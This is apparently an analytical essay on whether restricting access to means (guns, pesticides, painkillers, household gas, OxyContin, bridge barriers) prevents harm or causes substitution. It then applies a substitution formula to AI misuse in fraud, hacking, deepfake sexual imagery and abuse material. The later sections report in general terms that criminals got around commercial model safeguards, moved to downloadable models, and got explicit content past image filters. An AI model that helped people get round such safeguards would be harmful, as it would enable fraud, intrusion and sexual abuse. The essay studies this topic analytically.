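In a study published in April 2026, Goh and colleagues compared state suicide rates from 1981 to 2024, as Psychiatric News' *Requiring Handgun Permits, Waiting Periods, and Licenses for Concealed Carry* describes. Firearm suicide rates were 7% lower with handgun permits, 13% lower with waiting periods and 9% lower with licences for concealed carry. States with all three had a rate 25% lower than states with none. If each law worked independently, the combined rate would be about 26% lower (0.93 × 0.87 × 0.91 ≈ 0.74), so the laws don't appear to reinforce one another.

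The study can't show that the laws caused the difference. It also leaves most of the variation between states unexplained. In 2024 the firearm suicide rate was 1.4 per 100,000 people in Hawaii and 15.1 in Wyoming. Cutting Wyoming's rate by 25% would close less than a third of that gap.

RAND grades the evidence for each combination of law and outcome as supportive, moderate, limited or inconclusive. It is sparing with the higher grades, and few combinations get beyond "inconclusive", as The Trace (2024) notes. Napoletano (2026), in *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals*, summarises the ratings in the 2026 edition:

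| Law | Suicide | Homicide |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting periods | Moderate evidence of fewer firearm suicides; limited evidence of fewer suicides overall | Moderate evidence of fewer homicides overall; limited evidence of fewer firearm homicides |
| Permits to purchase | (see below) | Limited evidence of fewer homicides, both overall and by firearm |
| Minimum age above the federal one | Supportive evidence of fewer firearm suicides among young people; limited evidence of fewer suicides overall among young adults | |

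RAND's *Growing Evidence About the Effects of Gun Policies Provides Needed Information* (2020) found limited evidence that permit requirements reduce both firearm suicides and total suicides among adults. County Health Rankings' *Firearm licensing laws* gives a higher grade, calling the evidence that licensing reduces homicides and suicides "strong". Such grades depend on how many good studies exist as well as on what they found. In RAND's 2023 edition, the moderate rating for waiting periods and firearm suicides was based on only two qualifying studies.

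RAND rates homicide and suicide separately because a law could easily affect one and not the other. Cornell, Roberts and colleagues (2025) point out in *State Gun Laws and Firearm-Related Homicides and Suicides, 2017-2022* that the two have different root causes. A delay at a gun shop may outlast a suicidal crisis, but it does little to stop someone who already has a gun or buys one illegally. Guns might also prevent some homicides by deterring attackers, but they offer no such protection against suicide. Adding the two together could therefore hide a benefit for one or a harm for the other.

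The evidence on homicide is also less consistent. Edwards and colleagues found no effect of waiting periods on homicide. RAND is more confident that waiting periods reduce total homicides than that they reduce gun homicides. This is odd, because a gun law should affect gun homicides first, but it is probably because different studies measured different outcomes.

### Defensive use and owners' rights

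Supporters of gun rights object that these studies count the harm done with guns but not the good. Someone threatened by a former partner may want a gun immediately, but a waiting period applies to them too. NRA-ILA's *Waiting Periods* (2019), from the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association, calls the delays arbitrary and argues that they burden law-abiding buyers, add nothing to the background check and do not change how criminals get their guns.

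How often Americans use guns to defend themselves is very uncertain. *Defensive Gun Uses*, an analysis of a national telephone survey, cites earlier estimates ranging from 108,000 a year, based on the government's crime survey, to 2.5 million, based on smaller telephone surveys. The National Research Council's *Firearms and Violence* (2005) found that the gap came largely from differences over definition and measurement, and noted that even the smallest estimate means hundreds of defensive uses every day.

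Even a small share of false reports could greatly inflate the high estimates. Suppose that one person in a thousand really used a gun in self-defence last year, and that 1% of the others wrongly say they did. A survey of a thousand people would then find about eleven defensive uses, ten of them false. People who hide a real defensive use can't cancel this out, because there are so few of them.

A count of defensive uses also doesn't show how many deaths or injuries the guns prevented, or how many of those uses a waiting period would have stopped. A waiting period would probably have stopped only a small share of those uses, since most must involve guns that people have owned for longer than a few days, but nobody has measured it well. According to Napoletano, the 2026 RAND review found major gaps in the research on defensive use. Those gaps don't justify treating the benefit as zero.

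NRA-ILA claims that there is no evidence that waiting periods reduce suicides. RAND currently rates the evidence as "moderate", so there is now some, and it warns in *Improving Gun Policy Science* that inadequate evidence does not mean a policy has no effect. NRA-ILA is right that a longer wait adds nothing to the background check, but the delay itself is supposed to prevent suicides.

In *Billionaire-funded 5th edition of RAND’s gun policy report*, the Second Amendment Foundation, another gun-rights group, objects that the foundation Arnold Ventures funds the research, and calls the results anti-gun. RAND itself names Arnold Ventures as a funder. The funding is a good reason to check how RAND chose and graded its studies, but RAND rated many laws "inconclusive", which a researcher determined to condemn guns would probably not have done.

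Someone who believes that adults have a right to own a gun can oppose waiting periods while agreeing that they prevent suicides, much as many people accept the deaths that come with alcohol. The studies show roughly what a law would achieve, but not how much inconvenience or loss of liberty that is worth.

### Smaller packs of painkillers

Britain tried a much milder restriction in 1998. It limited how much of a common painkiller shops could sell in one pack, but left the medicine on open sale. The aim was for people to have less of it at home in a crisis.

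Steeg and colleagues summarise a review by Morgan and colleagues of twelve British studies of the change. Five of the six studies of hospital admissions found that admissions for self-poisoning fell by between 11% and 31%. Only three studies looked at deaths, and their results were mixed. Morgan and colleagues concluded that limiting availability in this way might not be enough by itself. A later review was more positive and linked the smaller packs to fewer deaths as well.

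Part of the disagreement is about what would have happened anyway, as it was with child-resistant caps. Many of the studies followed people for only a year or two after the change, and they used different comparison groups. If admissions had already been falling by 5% a year, they would have been about 10% lower after two years without any new rule. That would account for nearly all of an 11% fall but only about a third of a 31% fall. The trend before 1998 matters much more here than for the largest pesticide bans, because the effect is smaller.

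Researchers can check whether a pack-size limit caused a fall in poisonings by looking at poisonings with medicines the limit did not cover. If those fell as quickly, the cause was probably something broader, such as better treatment or fewer people harming themselves. If they stayed level, the limit probably explains more of the fall. Deaths are harder to judge than admissions because they are far rarer, so a few more or fewer in one year can change the apparent trend.

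It is reasonable to believe that the smaller packs kept some people out of hospital, but less certain that they saved many lives. Steeg and colleagues also describe a stricter measure in Australia, which made a group of painkillers prescription-only in 2018. A later study linked that change to fewer hospital-treated poisonings with some of those painkillers.

### How much weight the evidence can bear

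In their December 2025 overview, Steeg and colleagues rated 12 reviews critically low in quality, four moderate, one moderate to high and three high. One of the high-quality reviews, on preventing suicide on roads, found no studies that met its criteria.

The grade "critically low" is less serious than it sounds. A review received it for having two or more critical weaknesses, and the most common were failing to register a plan in advance and failing to list the excluded studies with reasons. These faults make it easier to choose studies that fit a conclusion, but several of the reviews came out before or soon after the main register for such plans opened in 2011. The grade also applies only to the reviews, and Steeg and colleagues did not regrade the 179 underlying studies.

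They found strong effects for some measures and weak ones for others:

| Measure | Reviews and studies | Main finding | Highest-rated review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barriers at bridges and similar sites | 10 reviews, 22 studies | Deaths at the site fell by 53 to 89% in the better reviews | High |
| Pesticide restrictions | 9 reviews, 47 studies | Bans cut pesticide suicides by 28 to 61% and all suicides by 7 to 45% in the better recent studies | High |
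| Limits on medicines | 5 reviews, 33 studies | Fewer hospital admissions; mixed results for deaths from smaller packs | Moderate to high |
| Firearm restrictions | 6 reviews, 38 studies | Small reductions, with weak methods | Moderate |

Ten reviews of barriers drew on the same 22 studies, many of them about the same few sites, so the evidence is less extensive than the number of reviews suggests. It is still good evidence, because the reductions were so large.

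The small effects for firearms don't show that guns matter less than pesticides. Steeg and colleagues suggest that poor data on gun ownership may hide some of the effect, and that restrictions may achieve little where households already own several guns. The gun laws were also much weaker. Bangladesh banned a whole class of pesticides, while most American gun laws only delay or screen new buyers.

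Nearly all the studies are observational, so these estimates are less secure than those from a good randomised trial. The falls in suicide after pesticide bans are large, recur in several countries and are concentrated where the banned products caused deaths, which is enough to conclude that the bans save lives. Waiting periods probably reduce firearm suicides modestly, though the size of the reduction is uncertain.

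The percentages don't transfer easily from one country to another, either. In the poorer countries that Rubbo and colleagues examined, pesticides accounted for 15 to 51% of suicides, against 8 to 12% in the richer ones. If nobody switched to another method, a ban that halved pesticide suicides would lower total suicides by about a quarter where pesticides account for 51% of them, but by only 4% where they account for 8%.

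## Whether people substitute another means

Those percentages hold only if nobody switches to another method. The main objection to restricting any method is that people will switch, so the restriction will change the cause of death without saving anyone.

### Counting substitution

Researchers usually measure substitution by comparing the fall in deaths from the restricted means with any rise the restriction causes in deaths from everything else. With full substitution, the two are equal and total deaths stay the same. With partial substitution, the rise is smaller than the fall, and with no substitution there is no such rise. The rise can also be larger than the fall, in which case the restriction has increased total deaths.

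Sri Lanka is an example of partial substitution. *Suicide in Sri Lanka 1975–2012* reports that suicides by other methods rose somewhat after the pesticide restrictions, but by much less than self-poisoning deaths fell.

Counting deaths can hide how many people switched, because the substitute may be more or less dangerous than the original. Suppose that a restriction stops B people from using some means and that a share q of them switch. Let f₁ be the chance of dying from the original and f₂ the chance of dying from the substitute. The number of lives saved is then

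B × (f₁ − q × f₂).

If everyone switches to a means half as dangerous, half of the deaths are still prevented. *Controlling Access to Suicide Means* (Sarchiapone, Mandelli and colleagues, 2011) makes the same point, that even where people substitute, more of them survive. But if only half of them switch, and to a means more than twice as dangerous, deaths go up.

### Household gas in Britain

British homes used to burn a poisonous gas made from coal. During the 1960s and early 1970s, suppliers gradually made the gas less poisonous and replaced it with natural gas. Kreitman (1976), in *The coal gas story. United Kingdom suicide rates, 1960-71*, found that suicides by gas fell in every age group and both sexes as the gas became less poisonous. He thought neither better psychiatric services nor voluntary agencies could have caused the decline.

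Total suicides in England and Wales also fell, from 5,714 in 1963 to 3,693 in 1975, while suicides were increasing in most other European countries, according to *British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications* (Clark and Mayhew, 1988). Gas accounted for 40% of the deaths in 1963, or about 2,290, and for almost none in 1975. Since the total fell by 2,021, deaths by other methods must have risen by about 265. Even if substitution caused that whole rise, it replaced only about 12% of the gas deaths.

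Substitution may not have caused the whole rise in suicides by other methods. Kreitman and Platt's *Suicide, unemployment, and domestic gas detoxification in Britain* found that these suicides closely followed unemployment between 1955 and 1980, with a correlation of 0.88. Unemployment was rising in the 1960s, so some of these deaths might have happened even if domestic gas had stayed toxic. But a high correlation between two rising trends is weak evidence that one causes the other, and Kreitman and Platt suspected that any link was largely indirect.

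The national total also combines groups that responded differently. *Method availability and the prevention of suicide* (Gunnell, Middleton and Frankel, 2000) separated the deaths from 1950 to 1975 by age, sex and method. Among women and younger men, a rise in fatal drug overdoses offset part of the benefit. Older men hardly switched methods, although they received more prescriptions than younger men for the medicines most often involved in overdoses. Having an alternative in the house was apparently not enough to make people use it. But older men's suicides by every other method also fell, which suggests that something besides the gas was improving for them.

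Results from other countries are less encouraging. In Scotland, suicides by gas fell by 4 per 100,000 people between 1962 and 1975, but the total fell by only about 0.9. In the Netherlands, gas suicides almost disappeared while the total rose by 31%. Clark and Mayhew (1989), in *Crime as Opportunity*, concluded that suicide was becoming more common in both countries for other reasons, which masked the benefit, but they admitted that their evidence didn't rule out substitution.

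The size of the Dutch rise supports them. Gas suicides there fell by 14 per million people between 1962 and 1973, while suicides by all other methods rose by 34 per million. Full substitution would explain only about 40% of that rise, so something else must have been pushing suicides up. The same argument doesn't work for Scotland, where other methods rose by less than gas deaths fell, so substitution could account for the whole rise.

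### A painkiller that became harder to misuse

OxyContin is an American brand of the opioid painkiller oxycodone that releases the drug over twelve hours. Many people misused it by tampering with the pills to get the whole dose at once. In August 2010 its maker, Purdue Pharma, stopped shipping the original pill and replaced it with one much harder to tamper with. As with household gas, the product stayed on sale with much of the hazard removed. Within four years, the number of people who reported misusing OxyContin had fallen by about 40%.

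But deaths from heroin more than tripled between 2010 and 2014. *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018) tested whether the new pill was responsible by comparing states. Before 2010, the share of people misusing OxyContin each year ranged from 0.26% in Illinois to 1.15% in Rhode Island. If the new pill pushed people towards heroin, heroin deaths should have risen most in states where misuse had been most common.

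People switched to heroin after OxyContin was reformulated in 2010 to deter misuse. Before then, a state's rate of OxyContin misuse was almost unrelated to its rate of heroin deaths. Afterwards, heroin deaths rose fastest in the states where misuse had been highest. Alpert and colleagues estimated that the reformulation could explain as much as 80% of the national rise in heroin deaths up to 2013. They found no net change in overdose deaths from all drugs, although their estimates for deaths from prescription opioids were imprecise.

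Evans, Lieber and Power (2018), in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, ran a statistical test on monthly heroin deaths to find when the trend most likely changed. The result was September 2010, the month after Purdue switched to the reformulated pill. They concluded that substitution was complete, with one heroin death replacing each opioid death the new pill prevented.

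A fairly small number of people switching to heroin could entirely cancel the drop in deaths among everyone else, because heroin is more dangerous than OxyContin. Alpert and colleagues cite a small survey of 153 OxyContin users in which a third said they had replaced it with other drugs. Of those, 70% had moved to heroin, which is less than a quarter of the whole sample.

The longer-term results look worse. *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses* (Powell and Pacula, 2020) extended the comparison of states to 2017. By then, overdose deaths from all drugs had grown more in the states where OxyContin misuse had been common. A state one standard deviation above another in earlier misuse had about 4.7 extra overdose deaths per 100,000 people that year. Powell and Pacula's explanation is that the new heroin users enlarged the illegal market, and that sellers then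 began mixing in fentanyl, a much stronger synthetic opioid. First-time admissions for opioid treatment didn't fall in those states, so there was no sign that the new pill stopped people from becoming dependent in the first place. These later estimates are less secure than the abrupt break in 2010, because a lot can change in a state over seven years.

*The OxyContin Reformulation Revisited* (2021) disputes the claim that the reformulation caused the heroin deaths. It uses sales data that include generic oxycodone, a close substitute that Purdue's change didn't affect, and estimates that generic oxycodone replaced 68% of the lost OxyContin sales. Heroin deaths were related to how much generic oxycodone a state used, both before and after 2010, and they didn't rise faster where OxyContin sales fell most.

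Sales include medicine for patients who never misused it, so the 68% doesn't show what people who misused the drug did. Alpert and colleagues relied on a survey that asked specifically about OxyContin misuse and showed people pictures of the pills. They also found that misuse of painkillers in general did not predict the rise in heroin deaths once they accounted for OxyContin misuse. When Powell and Pacula used OxyContin shipments instead of the survey, they got broadly similar but less precise results. The timing makes it hard to believe that the new pill played no part in the heroin deaths. The 80% is probably an upper limit, but on either account many people found a substitute.

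### Why gas and opioids turned out differently

Britain's gas suppliers changed the gas in every home they served, so a household couldn't keep buying the old kind. Purdue also changed its whole supply, and by the end of 2011 fewer than 1% of OxyContin prescriptions were for the original pill. Alpert and colleagues point out that no other company could legally step in with the same product. But other companies still sold oxycodone, so much of the supply was unchanged for people who wanted the drug and not OxyContin specifically.

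How close the alternatives were probably mattered more. Heroin has similar effects to prescription opioids, was often cheaper, and in many places was easy to find. Evans and colleagues tested this by sorting states into four groups, according to whether their heroin death rate and their oxycodone use had been above or below the median before 2010. Heroin deaths rose in all four groups, but most in the states that had been above the median on both. This comparison is more useful than setting Britain against the United States, because all four groups faced the same new pill at the same time. (Someone whose request one AI model declines may have an even closer alternative, another model in the next browser tab.)

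Dealers could also make money by supplying heroin when more people wanted it, but nobody had a business reason to offer a replacement for poisonous household gas as a means of suicide.

Demand also lasted much longer in the opioid case. A person who depends on a drug wants it again the next day and so has time to find a dealer, whereas a suicidal crisis may end before the person has found an alternative. In an American Economic Association summary of the research, Abby Alpert argued that treating the underlying demand might work better than disrupting the supply of one drug.

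These differences all favor the same outcome, so we can't tell from two histories how much each contributed. Only the availability of heroin has been tested directly.

### A review of restrictions on poisons

*Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates*, a review by Lim and colleagues, covers 62 studies from 26 countries on restrictions of pesticides, household gas, car exhaust and medicines. For 29 restrictions, they could compare suicides by the restricted poison with suicides by all other methods, before the change and five or ten years after it.

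In the median case, suicides by the restricted poison fell by 1.18 per 100,000 people, and suicides by other methods fell by 0.09. If people had fully switched to other methods, suicides by those methods should have risen by about 1.18 per 100,000, unless they were already declining. Lim and colleagues concluded that the restrictions had not caused an equivalent shift to other methods.

They also fitted a line to a graph of the two changes. A slope of −1 would mean that other methods made up the whole difference on average. The slope was −0.06, with a confidence interval from −0.25 to 0.14, which seems to rule out anything close to full substitution.

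The graph rules out less than that. Its fitted line predicts the change in deaths from the restricted poison from the change in deaths by other methods, whereas under substitution a fall in the first would raise the second. The middle half of the changes spanned 3.9 deaths per 100,000 for other methods and 1.6 for the restricted poisons. Because deaths by other methods varied so much for unrelated reasons, a line fitted in this direction would be nearly flat even if substitution were complete. A rough calculation puts its slope under full substitution at about −(1.6 ÷ 3.9)², or −0.17, which is inside the confidence interval. The medians are therefore better evidence against full substitution than the graph.

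The results also differed by type of poison. After countries made household gas safer, suicides by other methods rose by 25% to 66% in eight countries, fell in two and did not clearly change in three. After restrictions on medicines, suicides by other methods mostly fell or stayed level.

Lim and colleagues attribute the rises to the period, because most of the gas changes happened between about 1960 and 1975, when suicide by other methods was becoming more common anyway. Belgium fits this explanation well. Gas suicides there fell by only about 0.6 per 100,000, but the total rose by more than 5, far more than switching from gas could explain.

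They warn that background trends could also hide substitution. If use of other methods was already declining, some people could have switched to them without causing a visible rise, and a researcher would wrongly report no substitution. The 29 comparisons don't correct for earlier trends, and only four of the 62 studies used a method designed to separate a sudden change from an existing trend.

Even a good correction for background trends might not show whether people substituted another means for gas. One of those trends was that more people had sedatives and antidepressants at home. That could have raised overdose deaths even if the gas had stayed the same, but it also gave people who would have used gas an alternative.

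*Suicide epidemics* examines three periods in which a new method spread, two in England and Wales and one in Taiwan. Total suicides generally rose, though by very different amounts. If people always substituted, the new method would have reduced deaths from the old ones and left the total unchanged. Other causes could again have contributed to the rises, but this evidence also counts against full substitution, and it doesn't depend on restricting a method.

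### Barriers at particular places

A barrier at a bridge or cliff protects one place and leaves others nearby open, so it should be easy to get around. The large drops in deaths at protected sites therefore can't show on their own how many lives the barriers saved. Researchers also have to count deaths at other sites to check for displacement, meaning a shift in deaths from the protected site to those sites.

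Steeg and colleagues report a pooled analysis of seven studies that found "no significant increase in suicides at other sites". The best estimate was a 46% rise (rate ratio 1.46, confidence interval 0.84 to 2.54), but the data were consistent with anything from a 16% fall to a 154% rise. The estimate is too uncertain to show that people didn't go to other sites instead.

Another review, by Pirkis and colleagues, did find displacement. Deaths fell by 86% at the protected sites and rose by 44% at others nearby. The combined total fell by 28%, so the barriers still prevented many deaths. If the protected sites had accounted for about 55% of the deaths beforehand, which would make the three figures consistent, the rise elsewhere offset about two fifths of the reduction at the protected sites.

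Sarchiapone and colleagues describe a city in Australasia that removed the barriers from a bridge in 1996, after they had been in place for 60 years. Deaths there rose immediately. This is strong evidence that barriers reduce deaths at the site, because a general trend is unlikely to have changed at the same moment. It doesn't show whether they reduce deaths overall, since some of the people who died at the bridge might otherwise have died elsewhere.

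### From suicide to crime

Criminologists debate the same question about locks, lighting and cameras, which may simply send offenders to another street. Clark and Mayhew wrote *British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications* because they thought studying household gas could help answer it. They reasoned that suicide is about as strongly motivated as an act can be, so if blocking one opportunity prevents many suicides, blocking opportunities should also prevent crime.

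The argument refutes the claim that motivated people always find another way, but it is a much weaker guide to how many burglars do. A burglar who finds one house locked will probably still want the money the following night, and can try another house. That kind of demand is more like the demand for opioids than a suicidal crisis. Clark and Mayhew's 1989 results for Scotland and the Netherlands also made the gas example less conclusive than they had first thought.

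### Do crises pass?

The usual explanation for partial substitution is that suicidal crises are short, so an obstacle may delay someone until the worst is over, and that people tend to settle on one method, so they don't treat others as equivalent. Sarchiapone and colleagues give both as reasons for restricting access to means.

They overstate the first half, writing that crises are usually short and, if someone gets help before dying, "they will not be repeated". But the same review says that people who have made repeated or life-threatening attempts are at higher risk of dying by suicide, so some crises do come back. The Californian handgun research is also mixed on this point, since buyers' risk peaked in the first month but stayed raised for years.

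One of their examples supports a more modest version. After workers put barriers on a bridge in Bristol in 1998, deaths in the area fell from eight to four a year, although the number of incidents on the bridge did not fall. Staff said the barriers gave them time to intervene, so the delay saved lives whether or not the crisis would have passed by itself.

The evidence for settled preferences is better, though mostly indirect. One example is the older men in Britain who didn't turn to the medicines in their homes. Another is a comparison of suicides across New York City's five counties. Methods that were equally easy to get everywhere had similar rates in each county, and the differences between counties came from methods that were easier to get in some than in others. If people who lacked one method had simply used another, the counties with fewer options should have had higher rates of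 the methods available to everyone.

Lin and Lu (2011), in *Trends in solids/liquids poisoning suicide rates in Taiwan*, found something similar over time. Between 1983 and 1993, suicides by poisoning, mostly with pesticides, fell by about 70% among men and 74% among women, partly because fewer people worked in farming. Suicides by other methods didn't rise overall, though those methods were just as available as before, except among men aged 25 to 44, where a rise offset about a sixth of the fall. Lin and Lu suggest that most people didn't switch because few in Taiwan at the time thought of the alternatives as ways to die.

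Death records can't separate the two parts of the explanation, because someone whose crisis passed and someone who rejected every other method are both absent from them. To tell them apart, researchers would have to follow people who survived a crisis and ask what had stopped them.

Preferences can also change. Lin and Lu note that nearly every method became more common in Taiwan between 1991 and 2005, and that previously rare methods made up a growing share of deaths. They advise anyone planning a restriction to check which alternatives are already popular, but a check in Taiwan in 1985 would have missed the methods that spread later.

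## When harm follows availability, and whether AI misuse fits

The calculation of lives saved under substitution covered only the people a restriction stops, but a safeguard on use also lets some people through. Including them makes the formula slightly longer and shows how a safeguard can do well in tests but leave much of the harm in place.

### A formula for the remaining harm

Suppose that N people intend to do some particular harm and all try the same product or model first. A safeguard stops a share s of them. The rest get past it and succeed with probability q. Of the people it stops, a share r switch to a substitute, which gives them a probability q′ of succeeding. Because some people try much harder than others, the formula adds up separate groups:

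harm = sum over groups of N × [(1 − s) × q + s × r × q′].

The first term in the brackets covers people who get past the safeguard. The second covers those who give up on the original but carry on with something else.

In a hypothetical example, 1,000 people want an AI model's help with a crime. Of these, 800 are casual users and 200 are persistent users, who keep trying after a first obstacle. The model's refusals stop 90% of the casual users but only 20% of the persistent ones. Of the people who get the model's help, 5% succeed in committing the crime.

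| Situation | Harms by casual users | Harms by persistent users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Safeguard, no substitute | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Safeguard, equally good substitute | 14.8 | 9.9 | 24.7 |
| Everyone must use a poor substitute | 8 | 2 | 10 |

In the third row, another model works just as well. Of the people whom the refusals stop, 30% of the casual users and 95% of the persistent ones switch to it. In the last row, nobody can get the original model or an equally good one, and all 1,000 people use a substitute that works only 1% of the time.

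The refusals stop 760 of the 1,000 people, or 76%, with or without a substitute. The developer would therefore get the same test score in both cases, although the substitute doubles the harm. Testing this model alone can't reveal that difference, which comes from what other developers offer.

Casual users cause most of the extra harm. Only a small share of them switch, but there are many more casual users, and the refusals had stopped nearly all of them.

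The last row has the lowest total even though nobody gives up, because persistent users who would have got past the refusals no longer have anything good to use. But this result requires every good version of the capability to be unavailable, which is far more than a single developer can arrange.

The formula treats N as fixed, though an easy tool may attract people who would never have bothered with a harder one. It also assumes each person makes one attempt with each product, and it counts every harm as equal, which is a poor assumption for biological weapons.

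### When availability matters more than the safeguard

Without a safeguard, the harm in each group would be N × q. Subtracting the harm that remains with one gives the harm it prevents:

N × s × (q − r × q′).

This is small if the safeguard stops few people, or if so many switch to a good substitute that r × q′ is nearly as large as q. In the example with an equally good substitute, the refusals prevent 25.2 harms by casual users and only 0.1 by persistent ones. Stopping 60% of persistent users instead of 20% would prevent only another 0.2 harms in this example, compared with another 4 if no substitute existed.

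Cutting off access to a single model has the same weakness. Even if the developer shut out all 1,000 people, the total would fall only from 24.7 to 21.5, because so many would go elsewhere. A limit on availability has to cover the capability wherever people can get it. If q₀ is a person's chance of success without the capability from any source, making it unavailable to everyone prevents

N × (q − q₀)

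harms. That is a large number only if the capability makes a big difference to success.

Availability therefore matters more than the safeguard under four conditions. First, users control the safeguard, like a gun owner who has the key to his own cabinet. Second, they persist, which makes them harder to stop and more likely to switch to something else. Third, close substitutes exist, as heroin did for people who misused OxyContin. Fourth, the capability provides the part of the harm that people couldn't otherwise manage.

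Control, persistence and substitutes all make limiting availability a weaker safeguard. It also achieves little unless the capability is what someone lacks to cause harm, because a person who has a recipe but no ingredients gains nothing from a second recipe.

AI-assisted fraud, hacking, sexual imagery made without consent and biological weapons meet these conditions to very different degrees:

| Misuse | Do users control the safeguard? | Do they persist? | Are there close substitutes? | Is AI the scarce step? |
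|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Hardly necessary, since requests look innocent | Yes | Yes | Usually not |
| Hacking | Only with downloaded models | Skilled attackers do | Weaker ones in 2025, now closer | Sometimes |
| Sexual imagery | Yes, with downloaded models | Many don't need to | Yes | Yes |
| Biological weapons | Only with downloaded models | Probably | Uncertain | Not clearly, for novices in 2025 |

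### Fraud

Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, studied how criminals were adopting generative AI, using a collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels. Criminals had most clearly adopted it for work they had already largely automated, such as manipulating search results, running social media bots and some romance scams. They used it there as cheap labour to write and translate messages.

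Refusals can't do much about this. A friendly message to a stranger reads the same whether or not the sender is a fraudster, so a model has little reason to decline. If one model declined, many others could write the message.

But writing is probably not what limits fraud. Hughes and colleagues argue that many criminal businesses struggle to grow because of dull logistical work such as administration, managing customers and cashing out. A better message may bring in more victims, but the fraudster still needs a way to collect their money. So although availability matters more than refusals for fraud, limiting availability would be an odd response because it would mean restricting the ability to write and translate. Banks can make the payment harder instead.

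### Hacking

Hughes and colleagues found less change in hacking. Beginners gained little from AI coding tools and mostly used scripts other people had written, while those who could already program saved some time. The researchers found no credible account of anyone on the forums using a language model to find a new software flaw.

They also found that refusals helped. From late 2024, forum users complained that ways around the safeguards of the main commercial models had become hard to find and usually stopped working within a week. Many turned to models they could download, which were slower, much less useful and needed powerful hardware. In the formula, q′ was well below q, so the safeguard prevented some harm even among people who switched. This is good evidence that not every safeguard on an AI model is like a locked box whose owner has the key.

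It may not last, though. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan say publicly available models trail the leading ones by a few months at most. As downloadable models improve, q′ rises. Successful criminals have little reason to describe their methods on a forum, and the study did not cover state hackers or serious organised crime groups.

Counts of software flaws offer a broader test of whether harm rises as AI makes flaws easier to find. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026), a report from the security firm VulnCheck, reports 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026. That was 10% more than in the previous six months, while the number of published flaws grew by 45%. The ratio of newly exploited to newly published flaws was 1.4%, down from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023. Of the 1,061 flaws on VulnCheck's list of those found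 with AI's help, attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%, which is close to the overall rate.

That last figure is easy to overinterpret because the list contains only disclosed flaws, and an attacker who finds one with AI has every reason to keep it secret. The count therefore mostly reflects how defenders and researchers use AI. Garrity also points out that attackers may take months or years to exploit a published flaw, so the ratio for 2026 could still rise. Attackers are getting faster, though, and the median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days.

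By 13 November, VulnCheck's count of flaws published in 2026 had reached 100,222, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, and the share that attackers exploit was steady at about 1.4%. A steady share of a fast-growing total is not very reassuring. If it applies to the whole count, attackers had exploited about 1,400 flaws, nearly three times the number for the first half of the year. (The 1.4% may simply be the earlier figure repeated, in which case this calculation doesn't work.)

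Other organisations' lists also show exploitation rising, though their totals are not comparable. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, describes an analysis by Cisco's security researchers in which published flaws rose by 105% in a year and additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws rose by 37%.

Google's researchers are more worried, and conclude in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) that AI is measurably changing the pace of exploitation as well as discovery. They counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in all of 2025, so the monthly rate rose by about two thirds (Greig, *Google*, 2026). They suspect that attackers are using AI to study patches and public warnings, then attacking organisations that haven't updated their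 software. In one case, an AI agent found a flaw and a group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of its disclosure.

So hacking has increased along with access to AI, but by less than the large number of newly discovered flaws might suggest. These counts can't show how much of the increase AI caused. They also leave out the number of victims, and a single flaw may affect one company or thousands.

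### Sexual imagery made without consent

Of the four kinds of misuse, this one fits the conditions best. In April 2022, OpenAI released the image generator DALL-E 2 as a closed service. The company filtered sexual images out of the training data, blocked explicit requests and the names of celebrities, checked the finished images and suspended suspicious accounts. In *Video Deepfake Abuse*, Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) say they know of no evidence that anyone used DALL-E 2 at scale to make sexual images of particular people, though researchers did get some explicit content past the filters.

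Four months later, Stability AI released a comparable model, Stable Diffusion, and let anyone download the weights. It came with a filter that users could easily switch off. Within months, communities had formed to make sexual images of real people without their consent. New software soon let users add a person to the model from a handful of photographs, so victims no longer had to be famous.

OpenAI and Stability AI released similar capabilities in the same year on different terms, which comes close to a natural experiment. But OpenAI had also filtered its training data, while Stability AI had trained its model on weakly curated internet material that included a lot of sexual content. Some of the contrast may therefore be due to capability removal rather than restricted access, and a developer could filter the training data of an open-weight model too.

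Closed access alone doesn't prevent harm, either. In early 2026, people used the image generator Grok to make sexualised images of real people. Grok was integrated with the social network X and had few restrictions on sexual content. Hughes and colleagues cite it as an example of a model that enables harm without any technical adaptation.

*Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) gives the best idea of how many people have the downloadable tools. It identified almost 35,000 variants of image models for making deepfakes, with just under 15 million downloads since November 2022. Of more than 2,000 variants that the researchers examined closely, 96% targeted women. Many variants appeared to have a sexual purpose, but not all did. Downloads are an imperfect measure of harm, because some people may never use what they download and others may make thousands of images. The count also misses variants that people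 haven't shared publicly.

Other counts come from organisations that receive reports of abuse. According to figures cited by Kamachee and colleagues, reports involving generative AI to the main US hotline for child sexual exploitation rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024. These reports cover images and other uses of AI, such as writing grooming guides, and their number can also rise because companies look harder for abuse.

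The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British hotline, counts material that its own analysts have confirmed. IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) gives a total of 8,029 AI-generated images and videos for 2025, up 14% on the year before. The number of videos rose from 13 to 3,443. These figures imply that the number of still images fell by about a third. IWF (2026) later reported, however, finding more AI-generated images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, gives the numbers as 6,310 for the first half of 2026 and 4,512 for 2025.

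Swings like these probably partly reflect where the analysts happened to look, so I wouldn't treat any one year's change as a measure of how much abuse there was. The jump in videos is harder to dismiss, because video models were improving quickly at the time and the IWF's analysts believe that offenders were using them more as a result.

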